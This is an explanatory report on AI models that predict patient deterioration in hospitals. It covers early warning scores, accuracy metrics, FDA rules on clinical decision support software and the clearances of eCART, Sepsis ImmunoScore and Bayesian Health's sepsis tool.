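# Requirements for Deploying AI That Predicts Patient Deterioration in Hospitals

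## What deterioration prediction software does and who must approve it

Deterioration prediction software uses the data in a hospital's electronic record to estimate how likely a patient is to get seriously worse within hours or days. "Deterioration" usually means transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death within a set time. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) examined 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses in the northeastern United States. In 4.6% of them, the patient died on an ordinary ward or went straight from the ward to intensive care. Staff often respond late, and patients transferred late die more often and stay in the hospital longer.

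Deterioration prediction software is one half of a hospital's rapid response system. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (Pulick, Carey and colleagues, 2026) describes the two halves as identification, which is finding the patient at risk, and response, which is acting on that risk. The software's score helps the patient only if staff respond to it. This is often the job of a rapid response team, whose members have critical care skills and come to ward patients when called.

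### From vital signs to a call for help

Early warning scores add up small departures from normal in a patient's vital signs, for cases where no single measurement looks alarming. For example, a 70-year-old woman with pneumonia might have nearly normal vital signs at six in the morning, but by noon be breathing faster and have slightly lower blood pressure.

The best-known early warning score is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS). The Royal College of Physicians (2017), a British professional body, introduced it in 2012 and revised it five years later as NEWS2. It scores six measurements from 0 to 3 each and adds 2 points if the patient is receiving oxygen, for a total between 0 and 20.

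| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Patient at noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more | 22 (2 points) |
| Oxygen saturation, % | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less | 94 (1 point) |
| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | | No (0 points) |
| Systolic blood pressure, mmHg | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more | 108 (1 point) |
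| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more | 96 (1 point) |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused or not fully alert | Alert (0 points) |
| Temperature, °C | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less | 38.3 (1 point) |

Her total is 6. (NEWS2 has a separate oxygen scale for patients with a form of chronic respiratory failure, whose normal saturation is lower.) The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets a response for each total. At 1 to 4, a nurse assesses the patient and repeats the measurements at least every four to six hours. At 5 or more, the nurse informs the medical team at once, requests an urgent assessment and repeats the measurements at least hourly. At 7 or more, the patient needs continuous monitoring and an emergency assessment by a team that can manage an airway.

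So a doctor sees her soon after noon and starts oxygen. At one o'clock her saturation is 93% despite the oxygen and her systolic pressure is 98. Those changes add 4 points, bringing her total to 10, which is high enough to call the emergency team. The treatment depends on the cause. Pulick and colleagues had physicians review the charts of deteriorating patients and name the treatments that were, or would have been, lifesaving. Of 622 patients at one health system, 300 needed antibiotics or another antimicrobial and 231 needed a rapid infusion of fluid.

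### How a machine learning model differs

A committee set the points in NEWS, using hospital data, older scores and its members' clinical judgment. In a machine learning model, an algorithm sets the weights by finding the patterns in past records that best separated patients who deteriorated from those who did not. The current version of eCART, a commercial model, uses much more data than NEWS. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, trained it on 901,491 admissions with 97 inputs, including laboratory results, age, nursing assessments and trends. They used gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees.

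NEWS uses only the latest set of measurements. If the woman with pneumonia breathed 28 times a minute at 3 a.m. and her breathing then settled, her noon score does not reflect that rate. In eCART, however, the highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours is the most influential input. The model also recalculates whenever a new result reaches the record, so a blood test at 11 a.m. can raise her score before the nurse's noon round.

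Anyone can check a NEWS total by hand, but Churpek and colleagues concede that their model is complex and hard to interpret. A nurse who doubts one of its scores can't easily see what drove it. Some inputs also depend on what staff already suspect, so a model that uses them may partly reflect those suspicions. For example, doctors tend to order a lactate test, which can reveal poor circulation, for patients who already worry them.

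Five products come up again and again in US hospitals and in the research on them:

- The Epic Deterioration Index comes with the record software of Epic Systems, and it combines 31 measures into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, according to Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*.
- The Epic Sepsis Model, from the same company, predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection; its second version, released in 2022, allows tuning on each hospital's own records.
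- eCART (electronic Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage) predicts death or transfer to intensive care from any cause, and the company AgileMD holds its regulatory clearance.
- The Rothman Index, from the company PeraHealth, is a general deterioration score that runs the other way, so that a lower number means a sicker patient.
- TREWS (Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System) is a sepsis model that Johns Hopkins developed and Bayesian Health sells, as epocrates' *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (2026) reports.

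A score triggers an alert when it crosses a chosen threshold. Gallo and colleagues report that at Stanford Hospital, an Epic Deterioration Index of 65 triggered a message to the patient's nurse and physician, who then met for a short structured discussion with a checklist. At four of the seven campuses that Edelson and colleagues studied, alerts went to the phones of rapid response nurses instead.

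### Measuring accuracy: 1,000 admissions

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients and 40 of them deteriorate, a little below the rate Edelson and colleagues found. A model flags 24 of those 40 beforehand, along with 96 of the 960 who do not deteriorate.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 864 | 880 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

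Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flagged, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Specificity is the share of the other patients whom it did not flag, here 864 of 960, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who deteriorated, here 24 of 120, or 20%. Staff must therefore assess an average of five flagged patients to find one who is deteriorating.

That last figure is low despite the model's 90% specificity because far more patients stay well than deteriorate, so the 10% of them who are wrongly flagged outnumber the 60% of deteriorating patients who are correctly flagged. Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, hides this problem. The model's accuracy is 88.8%, while a program that never alerted anyone would score 96%.

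PPV also depends on how common deterioration is among the patients. With 20 deteriorations per 1,000 instead of 40, the same sensitivity and specificity give 12 true alerts, 98 false ones and a PPV of 11%. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second Epic Sepsis Model at four health systems, setting the threshold at each so that sensitivity was 60%. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, specificity was 96% and PPV was 20%. At Oregon Health & Science University, specificity was lower, at 88%, but PPV was higher, at 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. A vendor's PPV from another hospital is therefore a poor guide to the PPV at the buyer's own.

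Before comparing such figures, a reader needs to know what each study counted and how it defined deterioration. The example above counts admissions, but a patient may receive dozens of scores in one stay, and some studies count every score separately. Edelson and colleagues found that a NEWS of 5 had a sensitivity of 84% by admission and 52% by individual reading. Definitions of deterioration also vary. Physicians working with Pulick and colleagues reviewed 3,995 patients whom an earlier eCART had flagged and judged that 2,480, or 62%, truly deteriorated during or after the alert. The rest were false alarms, such as a pulse that jumped because the patient got out of bed. Churpek and colleagues used the newer version, counted each reading separately, and included only death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. They reported a PPV of 9% at the lower of their two thresholds. The model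 version and the threshold differ too, but much of the gap between 62% and 9% probably comes from the definitions.

Unlike sensitivity, specificity and PPV, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. In the example, each of the 40 patients who deteriorated can be paired with each of the 960 who did not, giving 38,400 pairs. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the deteriorating patient had the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. If the model in the example produced only "flag" or "no flag", its AUROC would be 0.75; a finer score could raise this by ranking patients within the flagged and unflagged groups. Edelson and colleagues, whose affiliations include AgileMD, measured AUROCs of 0.81 for the Epic Deterioration Index, 0.83 for NEWS and 0.90 for eCART. An AUROC does not show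 how many alerts a ward will receive.

The AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. Of the model's 120 flagged patients, 24 deteriorated, so an average predicted risk of 20% would be well calibrated for that group. If the model had instead doubled each of those risks, for an average of 40%, the ranking and the AUROC could be identical. Many scores are not risks, so a NEWS of 6 does not mean a 6% risk, and an eCART of 93 does not mean a 93% risk. Fang, Lim and Balakrishnan (2020), in *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics*, point out that calibration cannot be assessed for whole-number scores of this kind. Of the 48 validation studies they reviewed, only 12 tested or plotted calibration.

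Lead time is the interval between the first alert and the event. If the woman with pneumonia sets off an alert at noon and moves to intensive care at eight in the evening, the lead time is eight hours. A published median can depend on how the study counts missed events. Edelson and colleagues entered zero hours for every event that a score missed. At the stricter of their two thresholds, the Rothman Index flagged fewer than half of the events, so its median lead time was zero regardless of how early its successful alerts came. The median also depends on which event ends the interval. At Oregon, Wong and colleagues found a median of 10.3 hours between the alert and the moment the patient met the criteria for sepsis, but only 3.4 hours between the alert and the first sign that clinicians suspected it, such as an order for antibiotics. The shorter figure is closer to the time the hospital gains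 from the alert.

### Why the software is hard to regulate

A wrong laboratory test mostly harms the person tested, but a deterioration alert also affects other patients because it draws nurses and doctors away from them. If each of the 96 false alerts in the example took 20 minutes to assess, they would take 32 hours of staff time away from other patients. Edelson and colleagues warn that scores with many false alarms can divert nursing attention and critical care beds from patients who need them more.

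The software didn't flag the 16 other patients who deteriorated, but it may still have affected their care. A nurse who has come to trust the alerts may check less often on a patient without one. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions or on the absence of them. A regulator can count the 16 misses, but it is much harder to establish how many of them staff would have caught if the hospital had never installed the software. The Royal College of Physicians addresses this danger for NEWS by telling staff that their own concern about a patient always overrides the score.

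The software's benefit also depends on what happens after the alert. The College states that NEWS works only where trained responders are available at all hours. Gallo and colleagues note that their Stanford study evaluated the model, the alert and the bedside discussion together, so they could not credit any result to the score alone. The same software could help patients in a hospital with a night team and do nothing in one without. Successful treatment also makes false alarms harder to identify. If the team treats the woman with pneumonia early and she recovers on the ward, the data will show a flagged patient who never deteriorated, just as they would for a false alarm.

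### Who has a say, and in what order

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which software counts as a medical device and whether a maker may sell it. The health IT regulator, an office of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies electronic record software and has required it to give users basic facts about predictive tools. A hospital committee decides whether to use a model. Courts become involved if an injured patient sues.

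The logical order of work runs as follows:

1. Settle whether the software is a medical device.
2. If it is, obtain or confirm FDA clearance.
3. Put it before the hospital's committee.
4. Test it on the hospital's own patients, with the scores hidden from staff.
5. Choose the threshold and name the people who will respond.
6. Go live and measure whether patients benefit.
7. Watch for drift, a change in patients, data or practice that alters the model's accuracy.

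Responsibility for errors needs settling before the sixth step, although a court may revisit it years later.

When Edelson and colleagues published in 2024, the FDA had cleared two general deterioration scores, the Rothman Index and eCART. It cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis software in a letter dated April 30, 2026 (FDA, 2026). But the Epic Deterioration Index, which Edelson and colleagues called the most widely available score of its kind, had reached hundreds of hospitals by 2024 without any formal vetting.

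## When US law treats the software as a medical device

A company needs FDA clearance to sell a deterioration model only if the model is a medical device. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act's definition of a device includes software intended to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress narrowed the definition in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act removed five kinds of software from it, including electronic patient records and programs for hospital administration. The fifth kind, described in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the amended law, is some clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians make decisions about a patient's care.

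Decision support software avoids regulation as a medical device only if it meets all four criteria in that section. Under the FDA's interpretation of those criteria in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026), most software that alerts staff to a deteriorating ward patient is a device, mainly because staff have too little time to check the reasoning behind an alert.

The maker first decides whether its software meets the criteria, and bears the risk of being wrong. If unsure, it can ask the FDA whether the product is a device by submitting a "513(g)" request, or it can request a meeting to discuss the criteria.

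### The four criteria

| Criterion | To escape regulation, the software must | Typical deterioration model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns or signals from equipment that measures the body | Depends on how often the measurements come |
| 2 | Display, analyze or print medical information | Usually meets it |
| 3 | Support or provide recommendations to a health professional | Fails, because a single risk score is a specific output |
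| 4 | Let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it | Fails if the alert calls for urgent action |

Criterion 2 covers most of a deterioration model's inputs, including age, symptoms, laboratory results and single blood pressure readings. The FDA also expects well-understood and accepted sources to support each input's relevance to patient care. Lactate results have that support, but an input that improves a model's predictions is harder to defend if no study or guideline links it to deterioration.

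Under Criterion 3, the user must be a health professional, which includes nurses. The FDA accepts a list of possible diagnoses, treatments or next steps, even a ranked one, but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", which it says includes a lone risk score.

To meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language the software's purpose, its inputs, and how they developed and tested it. The display should also give details about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values. For the woman with pneumonia, it might show that her breathing rate raised the score and that her record had no lactate result. In a webinar on the FDA's previous guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), agency official Brendan O'Leary said that even models as complex as deep neural networks can meet the criteria.

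### Three examples close to a deterioration alert

The FDA lists 32 examples of software that it considers a device. Three of them resemble the products in this field.

| Example | What the software does | Criteria it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Analyzes patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and sounds an alarm | 3 and 4 |
| 23 | Analyzes information such as daily heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure to predict hospitalization for heart failure | 3 and 4 |
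| 24 | Analyzes hourly oxygen saturation and heart rate, for example from the electronic record, to spot deterioration and alert a professional | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

Example 11 describes the basic function of a sepsis model, and Example 24 describes that of a general deterioration model. Example 23 is less obvious, because the FDA considers the decision time-critical even though the patients may be at home, the data arrive once a day, and the agency mentions no alarm. Software can therefore fail the urgency test without monitoring patients minute by minute.

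### When repeated measurements become a "pattern"

Example 24 fails Criterion 1 because the FDA regards hourly readings as a pattern. It defines a pattern as "multiple, sequential, or repeated measurements" of a signal or from equipment that measures the body. Routine vital signs taken at separate clinical encounters generally do not form a pattern by themselves. Similarly, a single laboratory glucose result is medical information, while continuous glucose monitor readings are a pattern.

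The FDA does not specify how many readings make a pattern, but its examples narrow the range. The daily readings in Example 23 pass Criterion 1, because the FDA tells readers to assume that an example meets any criterion it does not mention. Hourly readings fail, as does a 24-hour series of troponin tests, which detect heart damage, when software analyzes the series to estimate the size of a heart attack.

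Ward measurements are often taken less than hourly but more than daily, and the FDA gives no example at the four-to-six-hour intervals that NEWS2 sets for low scores. Once the woman with pneumonia scores 6 and needs hourly measurements, her record begins to resemble the data in Example 24. A model meant for all ward patients will therefore receive hourly data from the sickest of them. A model that also uses trends, as eCART does, is probably even more likely to be treated as a device, because a trend requires several readings.

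O'Leary's 2022 rule of thumb was to ask whether clinicians would normally exchange the information in a hallway conversation. One might well tell another that a patient's blood pressure is rising, but would be less likely to discuss hundreds of readings. The 2026 guidance relaxes this test, so information can qualify even if clinicians don't commonly discuss it. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) notes that the FDA also deleted a statement about the importance of sampling frequency, and suggests that the agency may now be less likely to see a pattern in readings that are not truly continuous. But the FDA still cites sampling frequency in an example about intervals between heartbeats, and it kept the hourly readings in Example 24.

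### Why urgent decisions fail Criterion 4

A maker could avoid the pattern problem by using only the latest reading of each vital sign. The software would still have to meet Criterion 4, and the FDA does not consider software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet it.

The argument depends on automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because no alert came. The FDA reasons that urgency makes the bias worse, since the user has no time to weigh other information. A rushed clinician is likely to rely primarily on the software, even if the screen shows every input.

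In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only one publication, from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics in 2004. That is thin evidence for a rule about hospital wards. The concern may still be right, but the FDA has not shown how much time a nurse or physician needs to review an alert properly.

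At the FDA's March town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), agency official Aneesh Deoras said that neither an acute care setting nor a hospitalized population makes software a device by itself. An alert can qualify as non-device software if its recommendation meets all four criteria. Deoras added that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail Criterion 4. It depends on whether the clinician has time to consider the basis for the recommendation.

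### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA issued its first final guidance on these criteria in September 2022. The statute did not change, but the FDA published a revision of the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 after removing leftover references to time-critical decisions from the discussion of Criterion 3.

In 2022, the FDA held that time-critical software failed Criterion 3, and its webinar that year shows that it was already raising the same objection under Criterion 4. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA drops urgency from the general explanation of Criterion 3 and considers it only under Criterion 4, although some of the examples, including the three above, still mention the two criteria together. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that this makes no practical difference for software that was already a device.

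The second change matters more. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a risk score for a specific disease failed Criterion 3 and was therefore a device. In 2026 the FDA deleted that statement and announced enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device requirements, for software that gives a single output where only one option is clinically appropriate. That software still fails Criterion 3 and legally remains a device, so the FDA could later decide to enforce the requirements, as Gonzalez and Newberger note.

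This discretion covers only software that meets every criterion except Criterion 3. A deterioration alert that calls for prompt action is not covered because it fails Criterion 4. The FDA gives the example of a tool that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking status, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for this tool, but it does intend to if the tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Deoras confirmed that the 24-hour version does not qualify because of Criterion 4.

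### A 90-day estimate and a 24-hour alert

Suppose the hospital treating the woman with pneumonia runs two programs. The day before she goes home, the first shows her physician a 12% risk of death within 90 days, calculated from her age, diagnoses and latest lab results. The program lists those inputs and summarizes how its maker tested it. The physician uses the estimate to plan her follow-up appointments. The second runs throughout her stay. Every 15 minutes, it recalculates her risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours and sends an alert to her nurse's phone if the risk crosses a threshold.

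| | 90-day estimate | 24-hour alert |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | Meets it: separate test results | Probably fails once her readings are hourly |
| Criterion 2 | Meets it | Fails if the readings form a pattern |
| Criterion 3 | Fails: a single risk score | Fails: a single score with an alarm |
| Criterion 4 | Meets it: the physician has time to review | Fails: the nurse must act quickly |
| Result | A device, but probably within enforcement discretion | A device that the FDA intends to regulate |

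The FDA gives an example close to each program. It extends enforcement discretion to software that estimates 90-day and one-year mortality after a lung transplant to support planning before the operation, but not to software that predicts death in the hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. In their town hall slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) attribute the second result to Criterion 4. The pneumonia estimate is less certain to receive discretion than the transplant one, because its maker would have to argue that a single risk score is clinically appropriate for that use.

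The maker of the 24-hour alert might try to avoid regulation as a medical device by predicting further ahead. Mark Sendak of Duke asked about this approach at the 2022 webinar, suggesting that developers might choose a prediction window longer than the time a clinician needs to review the evidence. O'Leary replied that the FDA had set no single cutoff, since the answer depends on the condition and the setting, and advised developers to offer recommendations rather than alarms. Changing "24 hours" to "72 hours" would therefore achieve little if the nurse still got an alert by phone and had to act at once.

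A better candidate is a list of patients and their risks, with the main reasons for each, that physicians discuss on the morning round, when they would have more time to disagree with the score. The maker would still need to show that the decisions could wait, and also promoting the list as a trigger for emergency calls would weaken its case.

Software that only adds up a NEWS total may fall under a different policy. At the 2022 webinar, FDA official Jessica Paulsen said the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for simple calculations that clinicians routinely use, such as a risk score from a clinical guideline. That policy is more likely to cover a NEWS calculator than a machine learning model with 97 inputs. It is unclear whether it covers software that turns the total into an alarm.

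### Objections to the FDA's reading

The FDA acknowledges in the opening pages that its guidance is not binding, and a vendor may take another approach if it satisfies the law. But the four criteria are binding, so a vendor that rejects the guidance risks a court agreeing with the FDA's interpretation of them.

A more substantial objection is that the term "time-critical" appears nowhere in the criteria. McCarty (2022), in *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, reported that the regulatory attorney Brad Thompson attacked the FDA for adding it. The FDA answers that a clinician without time cannot "independently review" anything, and the statute uses those words. This argument is stronger under Criterion 4 than under Criterion 3, which does not mention review. But Criterion 4 concerns what the maker intends the software to enable, so a vendor could argue that a screen showing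 all the inputs and reasons enables review, whether or not a busy nurse reads it.

The law firm Covington notes that the FDA has still not explained when a decision is time-critical, or how a developer should judge that a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. O'Leary's defense of the missing cutoff is reasonable, since an hour matters more in a stroke than in a slow infection. The uncertainty mostly affects products that are not clearly urgent or clearly routine, such as a three-day risk estimate for ward rounds. Its maker cannot tell from the guidance whether it is a device, though the maker of an alert that summons a rapid response team can be fairly sure that the alert is one.

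Gonzalez and Newberger also raise the opposite concern, that the FDA may have put innovation ahead of patient safety. A badly tested risk score can mislead a physician even when the physician has plenty of time to review it. The 90-day estimate of 12% above could be used in patient care without the FDA checking its accuracy.

### How uncleared models came into wide use

Hospitals began adopting these models years before the FDA finalized its guidance on decision support software in September 2022. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had implemented Epic's sepsis tool since 2017, without FDA review. The FDA's 2019 draft guidance proposed leniency for some software that would still count as a device, but the final version left this out.

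Hospitals were also building their own models. MedCity News (2021) surveyed hospitals and found several using algorithms to predict the diagnosis or course of COVID-19, none of which the FDA had cleared. It also reported that the FDA had never reviewed many of the unmarketed models.

Epic publicly defends its models on clinical rather than legal grounds. In *For Clinicians, by Clinicians*, it argues that predictive models need analysis and tuning in each hospital, and describes a tool that lets a health system check the sepsis model on its own patients. Such checks are useful, but they do not settle whether the software is a device, because none of the four criteria depends on local tuning. To defend an uncleared alert under the FDA's reading, a vendor would have to show that clinicians have time to review the basis for each score. The makers of eCART, the Rothman Index and TREWS avoided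 having to show this by obtaining clearance.

The criteria do not distinguish between software that a company sells and software that a hospital writes, so a model can be a device even if the hospital that built it does not sell it. Not selling the model may still affect what the FDA enforces. When a clinician asked in 2022 about a self-built risk score, O'Leary pointed to a separate policy for tools that clinicians offer within their own practice or practice group, but did not say whether that policy would cover a model running across a large health system.

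According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to settle how the law treats models that academic medical centers develop and use. He thinks the law should regulate these models, but not as commercial devices.

In *Strengthening the use of artificial intelligence within healthcare delivery organizations*, Sendak, Liu and colleagues (2024) used sepsis software as a test case for the choices facing 6,129 US hospitals. They found that hospitals used this software widely and routinely, but they found no public report of the FDA acting against a hospital for using an uncleared version. No hospital had publicly said that it had switched off such software over compliance concerns. These findings do not cover vendors or rule out private warnings to hospitals.

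Asked at the 2022 webinar whether products already on the market without clearance would get a grace period, O'Leary did not offer one. O'Leary said that the exclusion had been law since 2016 and that the new guidance had not turned any product into a device. Developers with doubts should contact the FDA, O'Leary said, and could then either change the product to meet the criteria or seek authorization. Sendak and colleagues describe a harder choice for hospitals, between compliance and patient safety, because switching off an uncleared sepsis alert could remove a warning that staff rely on.

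## What the FDA asks for before clearing a deterioration or sepsis model

A company whose model is a medical device usually reaches the US market by one of two routes. If a comparable device is already on sale, the company submits a 510(k) to show that its product is substantially equivalent. If nothing comparable exists, it submits a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a new classification. The products compared below are all in Class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes for devices.

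### How a 510(k) works

The older device in the comparison is the predicate. Bayesian Health's submission for its sepsis software shows the steps:

1. The maker chooses a predicate. Bayesian Health chose Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the company Prenosis.
2. It shows that both devices have the same intended use, in this case helping clinicians assess a patient's risk of sepsis.
3. It lists the technical differences and argues that they raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness.
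4. It submits test results on the software, cybersecurity, usability and accuracy, including whatever the FDA requires of that class.
5. The FDA decides whether the device is substantially equivalent. If it is, the maker may sell it.

A device can differ a great deal from its predicate and still be cleared. The FDA (2026) found Bayesian Health's software substantially equivalent to ImmunoScore, which gives one result, from up to 22 inputs, for a patient whom a clinician already suspects of having sepsis. Bayesian Health's software uses 115 inputs and monitors adults throughout their stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. The predicate for eCART, a model for ward patients, was CLEWICU, which predicts instability in intensive care patients. eCART's maker, AgileMD, also cited the Rothman Index software as a "reference device" because that software already gave ward patients a risk score.

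Clearance brings continuing duties, known as general controls. The maker must register, follow quality management rules, label the device truthfully and report adverse events.

### How De Novo works

A company can file a De Novo request after the FDA rejects its 510(k) for lack of equivalence, or file one directly if it finds no suitable predicate. Prenosis filed directly for ImmunoScore in May 2023. By law, the FDA has 120 days to classify a device, but its decision on ImmunoScore took 333 days.

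The FDA must decide whether it can set rules that give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. In its order on ImmunoScore, the FDA (2024) named four risks: putting a patient in the wrong risk category, bias or poor performance in new populations, overreliance or misreading by staff, and poor or missing data. It set requirements for each risk, such as usability testing, labeling, and a display that helps the user interpret the result to address overreliance.

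The order also created a class that can include later products, which allowed Bayesian Health to use ImmunoScore as its predicate. Each later product still needs its own 510(k) because the FDA chose not to exempt the class.

### The special controls for each class

Special controls are extra requirements the FDA sets for one class of device. General deterioration models such as eCART fall under 21 CFR 870.2210, written for "adjunctive predictive cardiovascular indicators", which analyze cardiovascular vital signs to predict a patient's future cardiovascular status. Sepsis software falls under 21 CFR 880.6316. The consulting firm Innolitics reproduces the 870.2210 controls alongside eCART's clearance documents, and the 880.6316 controls are in the ImmunoScore order.

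| Subject | Cardiovascular indicators (870.2210) | Sepsis software (880.6316) |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Describe the algorithm, sensor hardware and data quality checks; test the software against a hazard analysis; describe safeguards against user error and component failure | Verify and validate the software; analyze hazards |
| Clinical data | Use representative patients; describe their demographics and the data's source, labeling and separation; justify any selection | Use representative patients and data; keep training and test data separate; justify the method of deciding who had sepsis; report all adverse events |
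| Accuracy | Justify the algorithm scientifically and validate it on independent data; report sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive value; show how the output relates to the event; give the expected time to the event | Report objective measures against the sepsis diagnosis; justify the performance goals clinically; give results by subgroup, site and data system |
| Imperfect data | Show consistent output across the expected range of data sources and quality | Test the effects of measurement error and missing inputs; show that higher scores mean higher risk |
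| Human factors | Assess the risk that users misinterpret the output | Show that users can operate the device safely and interpret it correctly |
| Display | No separate control | Show the information needed to interpret the output |
| Labeling | Outputs and their interpretation, time before the event, assumptions, compatible sensors and related warnings, expected performance, patients studied and results; a statement that the output is adjunctive | Development and test data, results, groups that may get worse performance, inputs and outputs, computer requirements, situations that may reduce performance; statements that the output is not the sole basis for judging sepsis and not for monitoring treatment |
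| After sale | No special control | Monitor performance, investigate changes, assess their effect on safety and tell users how the device is performing |

The last row matters to a hospital buying a general deterioration model. AgileMD must report adverse events, but eCART's device class has no special control requiring the company to check whether the model's accuracy has changed. A hospital that wants the vendor to do these checks should put them in the contract. It should also ask for the full labeling, which probably has more information about performance than a sales presentation.

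### Three clearances compared

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each device. The company writes the summary for a 510(k), while the De Novo summary for ImmunoScore gives the FDA's own assessment. That may explain why the ImmunoScore summary is much longer and more open about weaknesses.

| | eCARTv5 | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record and route | K233253, 510(k) | DEN230036, De Novo | K250680, 510(k) |
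| Decision | June 21, 2024, after 267 days | April 2, 2024, after 333 days | April 30, 2026, after 420 days |
| Intended use | Repeated scores for risk of death or transfer to intensive care, for adults on wards | One score for risk of sepsis within 24 hours, for adults with suspected sepsis and a blood culture order | Continuous monitoring for risk of sepsis within 24 hours, for adults in emergency departments and acute care |
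| Excluded or untested patients | Under 18; patients outside wards | Under 18; not validated in intensive care or labor and delivery | Under 18; not validated in labor or maternity units, within 90 minutes after surgery, or in unstabilized trauma |
| Study design | Past records from 2009–2023, then new admissions in 2023–2024 | Later analysis of records and blood samples already collected | Consecutive encounters, with later chart review |
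| Sites | 3 health systems | 3 hospitals | 4 hospitals |
| Size | 1,769,461 past and 205,946 new hospitalizations | 746 patients | 7,732 encounters |
| Accuracy | AUROC 0.83; sensitivity 49% and PPV 9% per score, at a threshold of 93 | AUROC 0.81; sepsis in 3% of low-risk and 70% of very-high-risk patients | Sensitivity 79% and specificity 90% per encounter; PPV 12% per flag |
| Subgroups | AUROC 0.81–0.86 across five racial groups and four conditions | Analyzed by age, sex, race, immune status and site; no figures published for these groups | No statistically significant differences by race, gender, age or ethnicity |
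| Human factors | Test mentioned, no details | 30 clinicians, all scoring above 90% | Passed, no details |

*(eCART's accuracy figures are from the new admissions, and its subgroup figures are from the past records.)*

The products have different intended uses. At noon, the woman with pneumonia is on a ward and nobody has ordered a blood culture. eCART and the Bayesian Health device could assess her, but ImmunoScore could not. If her doctor orders a culture at one o'clock, she becomes eligible for ImmunoScore. It also needs procalcitonin and C-reactive protein results, and hospitals do not routinely run those two blood tests together for such patients. If any of the 12 required inputs is still missing after three and a half hours, ImmunoScore gives no result.

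The 205,946 new hospitalizations produced 21.5 million eCART scores, or about 104 per stay, and AgileMD counted each score separately. The 49% sensitivity therefore means that about half the scores recorded in the 24 hours before death or transfer were 93 or higher. Patients with long stays or frequent measurements also have more influence on the results. At a threshold of 97, sensitivity was 34% and PPV was 14%.

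AgileMD advertised its evidence as covering nearly two million hospitalizations at 21 hospitals, with an "unprecedented level of real-world prospective data". The total is right, but only about a tenth of those hospitalizations were prospective. The prospective ones came from the same three health systems as the past records, so they tested whether the model kept working over time, but not whether it would work at other health systems.

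Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reports its main results for 698 patients, 151 of whom had sepsis. If a hospital had treated the "high" and "very high" categories as an alert, the software would have flagged 124 of the 151, for a sensitivity of 82%. It would also have flagged 185 of the 547 patients without sepsis, for a specificity of 66% and a positive predictive value of 40%. But 99 of the 151 already had sepsis when the result arrived, so the evidence that the software predicts sepsis rather than recognizes it comes from the other 52.

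The physicians who decided which patients had sepsis worked at the hospitals that treated those patients, although the FDA recommends independent reviewers. Prenosis had outside physicians review 70 of the cases again, and they agreed with the original decision in 68.

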